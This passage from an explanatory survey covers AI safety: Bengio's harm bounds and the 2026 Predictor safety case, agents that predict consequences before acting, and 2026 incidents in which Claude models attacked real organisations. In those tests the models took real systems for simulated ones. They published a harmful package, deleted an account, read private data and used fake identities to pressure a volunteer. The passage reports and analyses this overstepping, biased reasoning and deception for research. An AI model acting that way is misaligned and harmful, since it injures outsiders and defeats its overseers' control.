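With $\alpha = 0.004$, the rule keeps the rival theory, because 0.005 is more than 0.004 times 1. The bound is then 0.1, so the experiment is blocked. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the rule drops the rival theory and the bound is zero, so the experiment goes ahead.

The bound holds at every step, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's starting probability. The proof works because the true theory generates the data, so the data seldom count heavily against it. The chance that its probability ever falls below $\delta$ times the starting value is at most $\delta$. Dejavu's betting test uses the same kind of argument. For 95% confidence with $\alpha = 0.004$, the true theory must have started with a probability above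 8%. The guarantee still holds when experiments are chosen based on earlier results, as they are in a research cycle. It doesn't apply if the true theory isn't in the set.

### What caution costs

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, so the most rewarding levers tend to be the most dangerous. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about which features of a lever raise its payout, and it can make up to 25 pulls. A 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below $0.05/1024$, or about 0.00005.

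The cautious rule blocked almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to zero, so there were few explosions and little reward, but it blocked few actions when $\alpha$ was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed about as well as averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. In practice, then, it had no clear advantage over averaging unless it blocked almost every action. A real science has far more than 1,024 candidate theories, so $\alpha$ would have to be even smaller.

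With a risk limit of 10% per pull, the agent often died even under a rule that used the true theory, because the risks added up over 25 pulls, as they did for the robot beside the ledge.

Blocking an experiment has another drawback in a research cycle, because that experiment might have refuted the dangerous theory. It stays blocked unless a harmless experiment, for which the theories predict different results, provides enough evidence against the dangerous theory. Suppose a safe measurement gives a result that is ten times as likely under the harmless theory as under the dangerous one. The dangerous theory's probability then falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. With $\alpha = 0.004$, the rule excludes that theory, and the blocked experiment can go ahead. The tray robot's slow run provided the same kind of evidence.

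Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. The researchers suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour.

### Tampering with the evidence

An experiment designer rewarded for reducing uncertainty might do so in a harmful way, such as demolishing a bridge to settle whether it will still be standing in spring. If the theories being tested are about the bridge's present condition, the formula for information gain gives demolition a value of zero, because the bridge comes down whether its steel is sound or cracked. But a learned estimate of the gain could be wrong, and a designer might also interfere with instruments or records.

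In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues worry that the system might tamper with its sources of information. They propose excluding tampering from the hypothetical world in which the system plans its experiments. A question to the system would specify that its computations lie outside that world, or that its answer has no effect, for instance because somebody deletes it immediately. The scenario would then exclude plans to alter the system's own code or manipulate its readers.

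People do read the answer, so somebody has to assess its effects separately. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking a second copy of the system what would happen if people saw the first copy's answer. The hypothetical world must also be consistent with the data. If its premise has a probability of zero, the probability of anything else given that premise is zero divided by zero, and any answer would satisfy the training objective. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the system reject questions with impossible or extremely unlikely premises.

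Records of harm are a particular weak point. The 2024 paper compares a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when harm is recorded. As long as the records are accurate, the theories make the same predictions, so data can't distinguish them. If somebody corrupts the records, the new data favour the second theory, which doesn't count unrecorded harm. With a small enough $\alpha$, the cautious rule very probably keeps both theories until the records first become inaccurate. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the rule can block the first attempt.

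### The 2026 safety case

All of this depends on honest estimates of harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents a safety case, an argument that a system is safe under stated conditions, for one component, the Predictor. The Predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

Separate code, called the Scaffold, controls whether the answer is released. It queries the Predictor for the odds of a specified harm with and without releasing the answer, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log odds by more than a threshold. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and gets no prediction if the Predictor estimates a 30% chance that its answer would lead to harm.

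On this scale, an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as one from 10% to 18%, so the rule allows more added harm where the background risk is already high. The probabilities are also averages over theories, so the 2024 guarantee doesn't cover them.

The safety case is mainly about the danger that training might produce a Predictor with a hidden goal, which understates harm where doing so serves that goal. Its main premises are:

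- The training data distinguish facts from claims. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain source said so, and the Predictor learns to explain such statements instead of imitating them.
- Training is *consequence-invariant*. It rewards the Predictor for matching the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset, and never for what happens after somebody uses its answers.
- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting probabilities in order to steer events.
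- Among Predictors with similar training losses, dangerous ones are rare before training, and training doesn't make them much more common.
- A Predictor with exactly the right probabilities, given the data, would be safe behind the same Scaffold. This has to be assumed or checked separately, because many releases that each pass the test could together do serious harm.

The conclusion is a bound that holds at every stage of training:

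$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group with similar losses. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on both numbers being small. Neither can be calculated directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false assurances. In their example, a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

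They call this figure illustrative, and it depends heavily on the independence assumption. If one underlying flaw caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1%. The robot safety filters failed in a similar way when all the networks made the same mistake about the slippery zone. Researchers could show that $R$ is large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that $R$ is small.

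### Objections that the safety case answers

A system trained to predict accurately might learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor trains on a fixed dataset, so changing the world can't improve its training score. Later observations can be used only in a future training run, but in the research cycle the experiment generator influences what that run's dataset contains. The safety case assumes that nobody selects data to steer events, and such attacks are outside its scope.

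Some predictions make themselves true. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run on it, while a forecast that it is sound can keep it open. The Predictor therefore estimates what would happen if a particular forecast were released, a question that has a definite answer for each forecast. If several forecasts would each come true, the Scaffold chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that this moves the problem of multiple answers from the Predictor to the Scaffold.

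A Predictor might also contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. The proposed system can support an answer with a chain of plain-language statements, each with its own probability, and training penalises inconsistencies among them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, since some knowledge may never be put into words.

The safety case does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures danger by the probabilities that follow from the data, but does not establish whether the data are sufficient to recognise the relevant hazards. This is a large exclusion for real experiments. For example, an honest Predictor whose data gave no hint of the tray's magnetic catch would rate driving at 1.5 m/s as safe. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the Predictor's assessments with other, partly independent controls.

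### Who should run the experiments?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that a system that never acts can't learn what causes what. A barometer shows why this objection is serious. Its needle falls before storms, which could mean that the needle causes storms or that low air pressure causes both the storm and the needle's fall. More observation wouldn't tell these explanations apart, but moving the needle by hand and seeing whether a storm follows would.

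A commenter replied that assumptions can replace some interventions. Examples are that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing causes another. The post's author answered that a system relying on such assumptions would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist. The assumptions rule out many theories, and the 2026 safety case uses the one about time order. But they can't settle a new question when the remaining theories differ only in the result they predict for an intervention.

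So somebody has to intervene, but it doesn't have to be the system that designs the experiment. The system's data can include the results of experiments people have already done, such as medical studies. For new questions, the system can use the information gain to identify which intervention would help, and people can carry it out. The safety case responds similarly to the objection that a competitive AI must run experiments and gather information. People or the Scaffold can act, while the Predictor only estimates probabilities.

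The post's practical objection, that laboratories that let their AI explore will always be ahead, is harder to answer. Waiting for people adds little delay to a drug trial that takes months anyway, but SOOPER's race car made 60 decisions a second, too many for people to approve individually. However, human experimenters can veto a dangerous proposal whose estimated harm was too low, provided they recognise the danger themselves.

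The more recent papers also give experiment design a smaller role. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, write that if two theories fit the data equally well, the system averages over them and has no drive to find an experiment that would decide between them. The generator in the 2025 proposal, by contrast, is trained to find such experiments. The two designs are compatible if the generator is a separate component whose rewards never affect the Predictor's training. The safety case says that any learned component that chooses tools should count only better predictions as success. It leaves the design of a system with tools to later work, so it doesn't establish that an experiment generator would be safe.

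### What has been built

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is developing Scientist AI. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was under way and included tests of each component at increasing scales. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, still described the system as being built, and LawZero's *Research* page lists papers but no finished system.

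Important parts of Scientist AI exist only as specifications. The safety case lists what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but gives no complete algorithm for it. Neither the 2025 proposal nor the safety case reports a run of the research cycle. The slot machine experiment tested only the harm bounds, in a game where the true theory was always among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues propose adapting existing language models in the short term to explain how a proposed action might cause harm and to estimate the risk.

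## Language-model agents that predict consequences before acting

Bengio and colleagues suggested having a language model explain how an action might cause harm before anyone takes it. Agents built on language models can already do something similar. These agents follow instructions in ordinary language by clicking, typing or calling software tools. Before each action, an agent can use a model to predict the result, and choose a different action if the prediction looks bad. The model acts as a simulator, much as video models do for robots, but it often describes the outcome in words and predicts only one step ahead.

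### Actions that can't be undone

An agent can search for a way to complete a task by trying one path and going back if it fails. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this works on a test copy of a website, which researchers can reset, but not on a real one, where the agent may already have placed an order. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable plane ticket.

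*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that should have stopped to ask. In one test, an instruction to archive a single file became one to permanently delete everything in a documents folder, and Gemini 3 Flash carried it out without asking for confirmation. In another, three models read an account balance and then ordered a transfer of $5 million, which failed only because the account didn't hold enough money.

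### Propose, predict, score, act

Gu and colleagues' agent, WebDreamer, repeats four steps:

1. A language model proposes several actions and drops the irrelevant ones.
2. A world model, which is also a language model, describes in a sentence or two how each action would change the page.
3. A language model scores each predicted result as 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if it would be on track and 0 if something would be wrong. The agent averages the scores over several predictions.
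4. The agent takes the action with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again.

WebDreamer can simulate longer sequences of actions, but simulating one step ahead worked best. On test copies of three websites, it completed 23.6% of tasks, compared with 17.6% for an agent that acted without simulating. An agent that tried actions on the site itself and reset it after mistakes completed 26.2%, but took more than four times as long as WebDreamer. On 100 tasks on real websites, where resetting is impossible, WebDreamer completed 37% and the agent without simulation 26%.

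WebDreamer's score measures progress on the task and doesn't account for harm. If a user asks for more disk space, deleting the family photographs would complete the task and could score 1, while moving them to another drive one folder at a time would score 0.5. WebDreamer also has no rule for approving actions, such as a minimum score, so the agent takes the highest-scoring action even if every predicted outcome is bad.

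### When simulation is optional

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested whether agents use a simulator well when they can choose when to use it. On each turn, the agent picks some actions and decides whether to run them in the real environment or in the simulator. Either way, the result is added to the record that the agent reads before its next turn. The researchers compared this agent with one that didn't know about the simulator and one that was told to simulate before every real action.

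The experiments tested nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on four interactive tasks: crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, finding an object in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. For these tasks the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so bad predictions can't explain the results. The models also answered questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator.

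The agents varied widely in how often they used the simulator. On the interactive tasks, Llama-4-Maverick used it at least once in 99.6% of runs, GPT-5 in 21% and the smallest Qwen model in 7%. On the image questions, five of the nine models used it less than 1% of the time, and GPT-5 never did.

Access to the simulator seldom helped. Average success on the interactive tasks fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six models, stayed the same for one, and rose by 1 or 2 points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On the frozen lake, however, GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89%. When the researchers required simulation, all nine models had lower average success than they did without a simulator. GPT-5 dropped from 47% to 38%, and GPT-4o-mini from 27% to 4%.

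The results with required simulation may make foresight look worse than it is. Each run had at most 15 turns, and each simulation counted as a turn. GPT-4o-mini spent about 12 of its 14 turns simulating, which left about two for real actions, so some of its failures probably came from running out of turns.

To find other causes, Qian and colleagues studied 60 cases by hand and had GPT-4o classify the rest. (GPT-4o agreed with them on the main cause in 82% of the 60.) They found three kinds of failure:

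- **Choosing what to simulate.** Agents often simulated only the plan they already favoured. If the plan rested on a mistake, the request could contain the same mistake, and the simulation seemed to confirm it.
- **Interpreting the result.** Vague requests produced ambiguous pictures, which the agents then misread. This was the main problem with the image questions.
- **Acting on it.** Agents went round in loops, planning again and again without making progress.

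Runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often, though agents may also call the simulator more on harder tasks. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem without an external simulator. In simple grid worlds, agents often had the relevant information, as measured from their reports and internal states, but didn't act on it.

### Training a model to use its imagination

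Training might help agents that have trouble using good predictions. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) trains one model, Agima, to propose actions, draw the results and compare plans. One of its four test environments is Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and makes the puzzle unsolvable.

In the first stage of training, Agima imitates examples made from expert solutions. The simplest examples alternate each move with a picture of the resulting board. Others also show a Sokoban push that would make the puzzle unsolvable, the resulting board and a decision to reject the push. A third kind shows two plans carried out in full and the choice of one that works. A search program determines in advance which pushes and plans fail, so the choices in the examples are correct.

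The second stage is reinforcement learning. Agima makes eight attempts at each puzzle, planning entirely from its own pictures and without being told when to consider a second plan. The training program then carries out each final plan on the real board and gives a reward of 1 if it solves the puzzle and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the wording of the more successful attempts more likely.

The best-known result comes from the first stage alone. Agima was trained on puzzles with two boxes and then tested on puzzles with four. The comparison model started from the same network and was trained on the same tasks, but it predicted only moves, not pictures.

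| Real board shown | Agima | Moves only |
|---|---|---|
| After every 3 moves | 53% | 10% |
| After every 5 moves | 40% | 2% |
| After every 10 moves | 15% | 0% |
| Only at the start | 19% | 0% |

In Sokoban, with the board shown every five moves, replacing Agima's pictures with blank images cut its success rate from 40% to 1%. Replacing them with correct images raised it only from 40% to 43%, so errors in the pictures reduced success very little. Errors reduced success much more in Pacman, where the agent must also predict a moving ghost, and correct images raised the rate from 37% to 81%.

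Reinforcement learning then improved how Agima used its predictions. The test puzzles had three or four boxes and were built around traps, and Agima saw the board only at the start. The version trained to compare whole plans improved from 30% to 41%, and the version trained to check single moves improved from 30% to 50%. The whole-plan version also began to predict the outcome of one plan and consider another only if it expected the first to fail. More than 95% of the plans it rejected this way did fail when they were carried out anyway.

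Agima's approvals were much less reliable than its rejections. It went ahead without a second plan in about 69% of these puzzles, but solved only 41% overall. Even if every success came from a first plan, at least four in ten of the plans it approved this way must have failed. A rule for approving irreversible actions needs its approvals to be more reliable than its rejections, since a wrong approval usually does more damage than a wrong rejection.

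Qian and colleagues' agents had a perfect simulator but no training in how to use it, and none solved more than 14% of the study's Sokoban puzzles. Agima had an imperfect simulator but a lot of practice. The studies used different puzzles and models, so their results aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that models can learn to use foresight. Agima learned this in games with fixed rules, though, where a program can label every fatal mistake in advance.

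### Where predictions and consequences differ

Software is harder to predict than Sokoban. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model to predict how a computer's command line would respond, which raised its accuracy from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, the trained model changed the right setting because it predicted that a mail server would reject an unknown recipient before looking up where to send the message. But if errors were independent, the chance of ten correct predictions in a row would be only $0.783^{10}$, or about 9%.

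*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes analysing such errors as roboticists do, by asking which part of the simulated environment is wrong. It divides the sim-to-real gap into four parts. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division and links each of its tests to a known software fault or a published study. The table draws on both papers.

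| Part | In the simulator | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Users write in English | A user writes in Chinese, and the agent enters a Chinese value where the tool accepts only English |
| Available actions | Every tool has its own name | Two servers offer tools with the same name, and the agent software freezes |
| Dynamics | Every call gets an answer | A tool doesn't respond, and a program with no time limit waits forever |
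| Reward | Only a correct result counts | The tool charges a fee that the score ignores |

Zhou and colleagues ran 21 models on 199 short tasks and measured how much different changes lowered accuracy. Typing errors and rewording, which affect what the model observes, lowered it by less than 5%. Failed tool calls lowered it by about 30%, and misleading information about a tool's cost or speed by about 40%. Larger models weren't reliably better. Changing the language of a request can lower accuracy more than typing errors do. Liu and colleagues cite figures showing that GPT-5's error rate was 13.5% for requests in English and 28.5% in Chinese.

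Zhou and colleagues also trained a small model on tasks with varied wording, tools and descriptions, much as engineers vary the friction in a robot simulator. The training included no failed calls, but it reduced the loss from them by about 27%, apparently because the model had learned to keep trying.

Retrying a failed call is useful for looking up the weather but dangerous for payments. Suppose a bank processes a payment but its confirmation never arrives. An agent that predicts "the call failed, so no money has moved" will pay again. Zhou and colleagues' test gives full credit for retrying with the correct tool, which is reasonable for measuring task success but not safety.

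### Finishing the task and avoiding harm

Most of these studies measured only how well agents performed their tasks. Gu, Chae, Qian and their colleagues measured performance on web tasks, games and similar problems, and *Train an Imaginative Agent* did the same for games. Zhou and colleagues counted correct tool calls, and Liu and colleagues set out a research agenda. In the frozen-lake game, for example, falling into a hole and running out of turns both count as failures, though only the first resembles an accident.

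Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured safety in *SafePred*. Their system gives a language model written safety rules and asks it to predict an action's immediate result and later effects. The system converts the predicted rule violations into a risk score and blocks the action if the score is above a threshold. The agent then receives an explanation and proposes a different action. In the paper's example, an agent upgrades a computer's main copy of Python, a programming language, to make one project run. The upgrade looks harmless but breaks other programs that need the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the whole system.

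*SafePred* reports safety scores above 97.6% on two sets of tests covering malicious instructions hidden in web pages and the agent's own mistakes. On one set, agents completed up to 21.4% more of their work than they did with filters that judge only the present situation.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues got more mixed results from a similar design in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026). They tested newer models than Qian and colleagues did, under three conditions: no predictions, optional predictions, and a binding check that could block an action. Optional predictions raised the safety score on digital office tasks for two models and lowered it for two others. On household tasks in a simulated home, GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for a prediction. The table compares no predictions with the binding check.

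| Model | Office tasks: safety score | Office tasks: completion score | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23% → 22% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20% → 33% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28% → 21% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 28% → 26% |

The binding check made all four models safer on the office tasks, but required processing about six times as much text. On the household tasks, it helped only one model. The household results also show that task completion can be a misleading measure of safety. Without predictions, GPT-5.6-Terra completed 97.5% of the tasks, but the tests confirmed only 27.5% as both complete and safe.

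Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the safety gains came from the content of the predictions. With Qwen3.5-27B on the office tasks, they replaced the predictions with irrelevant text. The safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while the completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, completion dropped to 13.7 and safety reached 90.1, since an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules.

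Better predictions of single steps didn't make the agent much safer. Running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and reporting what happened gave a safety score of 84.7, about the same as with the language model's predictions, because the agent could still break a rule later in the task. The language models were also worse at predicting risks several steps ahead. This often didn't show in their overall accuracy, because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are dangerous, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but detects none of the dangerous ones.

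An agent can also test a prediction before relying on it. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, have the agent predict what an action will change, list specific ways the prediction could be wrong, and check each one using what it has already seen or further actions that change nothing. Before deleting a folder of supposedly temporary files, for instance, it could list the contents. The agent goes ahead only if the checks rule out every suspected problem. On difficult tasks, this raised the success rate by 14.9 percentage points over the best alternative when the model reasoned at length before answering, and by 25.2 points when it didn't. Oh and colleagues report task success, not harm avoided, but as in the tray robot's slow run, the agent uses a harmless observation to decide whether a riskier action is safe.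 The checks can also miss the same kind of hazard, since a list of files won't show that another program needs one of them.

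## Real systems taken for simulated ones: the Claude evaluation incidents of 2026

An agent that predicts consequences well can still do harm if it wrongly concludes that it is acting in a simulator. This happened in 2026 during tests of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on July 30, describes how Claude models attacked real organisations during exercises that Anthropic had told them were simulated.

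The exercises were *capture-the-flag* challenges, a common test of hacking skill. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic runs these tests to learn what a model could do if misused, so it turns off the filters that normally block attacks. This is safe only if the test network is isolated. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built these test environments.

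### Four incidents in seven runs

Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. In an alignment assessment published in September, it added a fourth incident, a single run from January that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found no other case as serious.

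| Model | What led it outside the exercise | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Its plan relied on a public software registry | Published a harmful package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically | Got into another organisation's systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |
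| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user data and, in one run, deleted a user's account | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Got into an outside system and read one person's private data | It used up its allowance of text |

Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task when its target became unreachable, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

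### How the models interpreted the evidence

The models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can read how the models interpreted their surroundings. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and wrong. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. When security scanners installed the package, it assumed the scanners were scripted characters in the exercise.

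To find out how ambiguous the evidence was, Anthropic showed each response from the outside systems to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of the responses as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5's reasoning had clearly identified only 1% as real. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently during the task.

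Anthropic also paused the saved transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

The internal research model investigated the question much more thoroughly. It ran tests and wrote about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, but concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of its evidence pointed to a real system, while the model itself had judged that 31% did.

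Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it was reachable from the test network and had the right name. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated either. It treated the outside machines as part of the exercise and never questioned whether it was allowed to attack them. So even a perfect test for telling real systems from simulated ones might not have stopped these two models.

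### Replaying a transcript with altered evidence

A model's written reasoning may not show what caused its actions. Anthropic therefore used *resampling*, which works like a controlled experiment:

1. The researchers cut a saved transcript just before an important decision.
2. They change one thing, such as adding evidence that the internet is real.
3. The model continues from there many times. In longer replays, another Claude model makes up the responses of the outside systems, so nothing real is at risk.
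4. A language model checks how often the harmful action occurs, and the researchers compare the rate with that of the unaltered transcript.

The researchers replayed the point at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added signs of a real internet, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, the same as before. Only an unambiguous line stating that the host was live on the public internet, and not a replica, stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

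Without a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 never stopped in the replays. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next step, it stopped in 90% of them. That fell to 55% if the model had taken one more turn since the reminder, and to 40% after three turns. Anthropic calls this the "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

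The internal research model had stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays, and in none when the company name was made up. It backed off every time when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when they started it with a statement that the environment was simulated.

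Opus 4.7 acted less often when it saw signs that access was not permitted. In the unaltered replays, it took some action against the real company's system in about 69% of cases. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A banner stating that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions only read information. A direct note from the operator prohibiting access lowered the rate to zero.

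Resampling has weaknesses too. The added evidence may look unnatural, and each replay keeps everything the model did before the cut, so some of the bad behaviour may continue what came earlier. Comparisons between altered and unaltered replays are more reliable than any single percentage.

### Anthropic's first explanation and its second

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to an operational failure. It had told the models they had no internet access, so they arguably had good reason to treat what they found as simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three, an internal research model, had stopped once it realised its target was real.

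By September, Anthropic had written that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the behaviour to *biased reasoning*, meaning the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and *recklessness*, meaning they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

The replays support the second explanation. Mythos 5's behaviour hardly changed when it began to write that the target might be real. If a false belief had been the whole problem, it should have become more careful. The replays also make the internal research model's case less encouraging, because a 5.5% chance of stopping suggests that the original outcome was partly luck. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. But if the same reasoning error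 affected every decision, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

The first explanation is partly right. None of this would have happened on a sealed network, and the unambiguous line did stop the original plan, so Mythos 5's conclusion about its environment had some influence. It is less certain whether the model internally recognized that the environment was real. Anthropic used experimental tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5's reasoning called the environment simulated, the translation indicated that it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the translations are sometimes made up.

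Most of this analysis comes from Anthropic, which trained the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend.

### A habit learned in simulation

Anthropic didn't find a single cause for the biased reasoning, but the models' training offers a partial explanation. Much of that training takes place in simulated environments, so the models may have learned that "simulated" is usually the right answer when they are unsure where they are. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model also justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the website or program was fake. In one episode, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was in "a sandbox anyway".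 The payment harmed nobody because the model was indeed in a sandbox, but the same reasoning is dangerous when the model mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

Training can also teach a model to stop. Anthropic had built exercises with impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. A version trained with more exercises of this kind averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

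### Recreating the incidents in a simulator

The incidents involved only a few runs, so Anthropic built new tests to see how often such behaviour occurs. In one, an automated system simulates a realistic internet and gives the model a capture-the-flag task solvable only by going outside the permitted scope. The researchers counted runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

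In every run with severe harm, the model had stated that the situation was fake in some way. In 76% of these runs with Mythos 5, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. The newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to cause severe harm when they did.

But in these tests the models were right. If a simulated person's messages read like a language model's, a model has good reason to conclude that no real person is there. The automated system also tries to provoke bad behaviour. The percentages therefore can't predict how often a model would harm a real person. They are more useful for comparing models, though Anthropic is cautious about the exact ranking. In replays of the original transcripts, for instance, Mythos 5.1 held back fairly consistently, but Opus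 5 almost never did at the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its neighbours.

This is an awkward form of the sim-to-real gap. A simulated test can measure how a model acts when it concludes that a realistic environment is fake, but the model is right to conclude this during the test and would be wrong only in the real world.

### When internet access was intended

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools for a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its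 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the challenge seem impossible without going out of scope. The faulty instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope in runs with correct instructions.

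In August, AISI wrote that it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. The agent's reasoning was inconsistent. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews, 2026) quotes the agent as writing, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real," referring to the website that hosts the project. Yet the agent apparently went on to treat the project's developers as part of the exercise.

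AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on October 23. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation for AISI. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for calling its targets simulated, and often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

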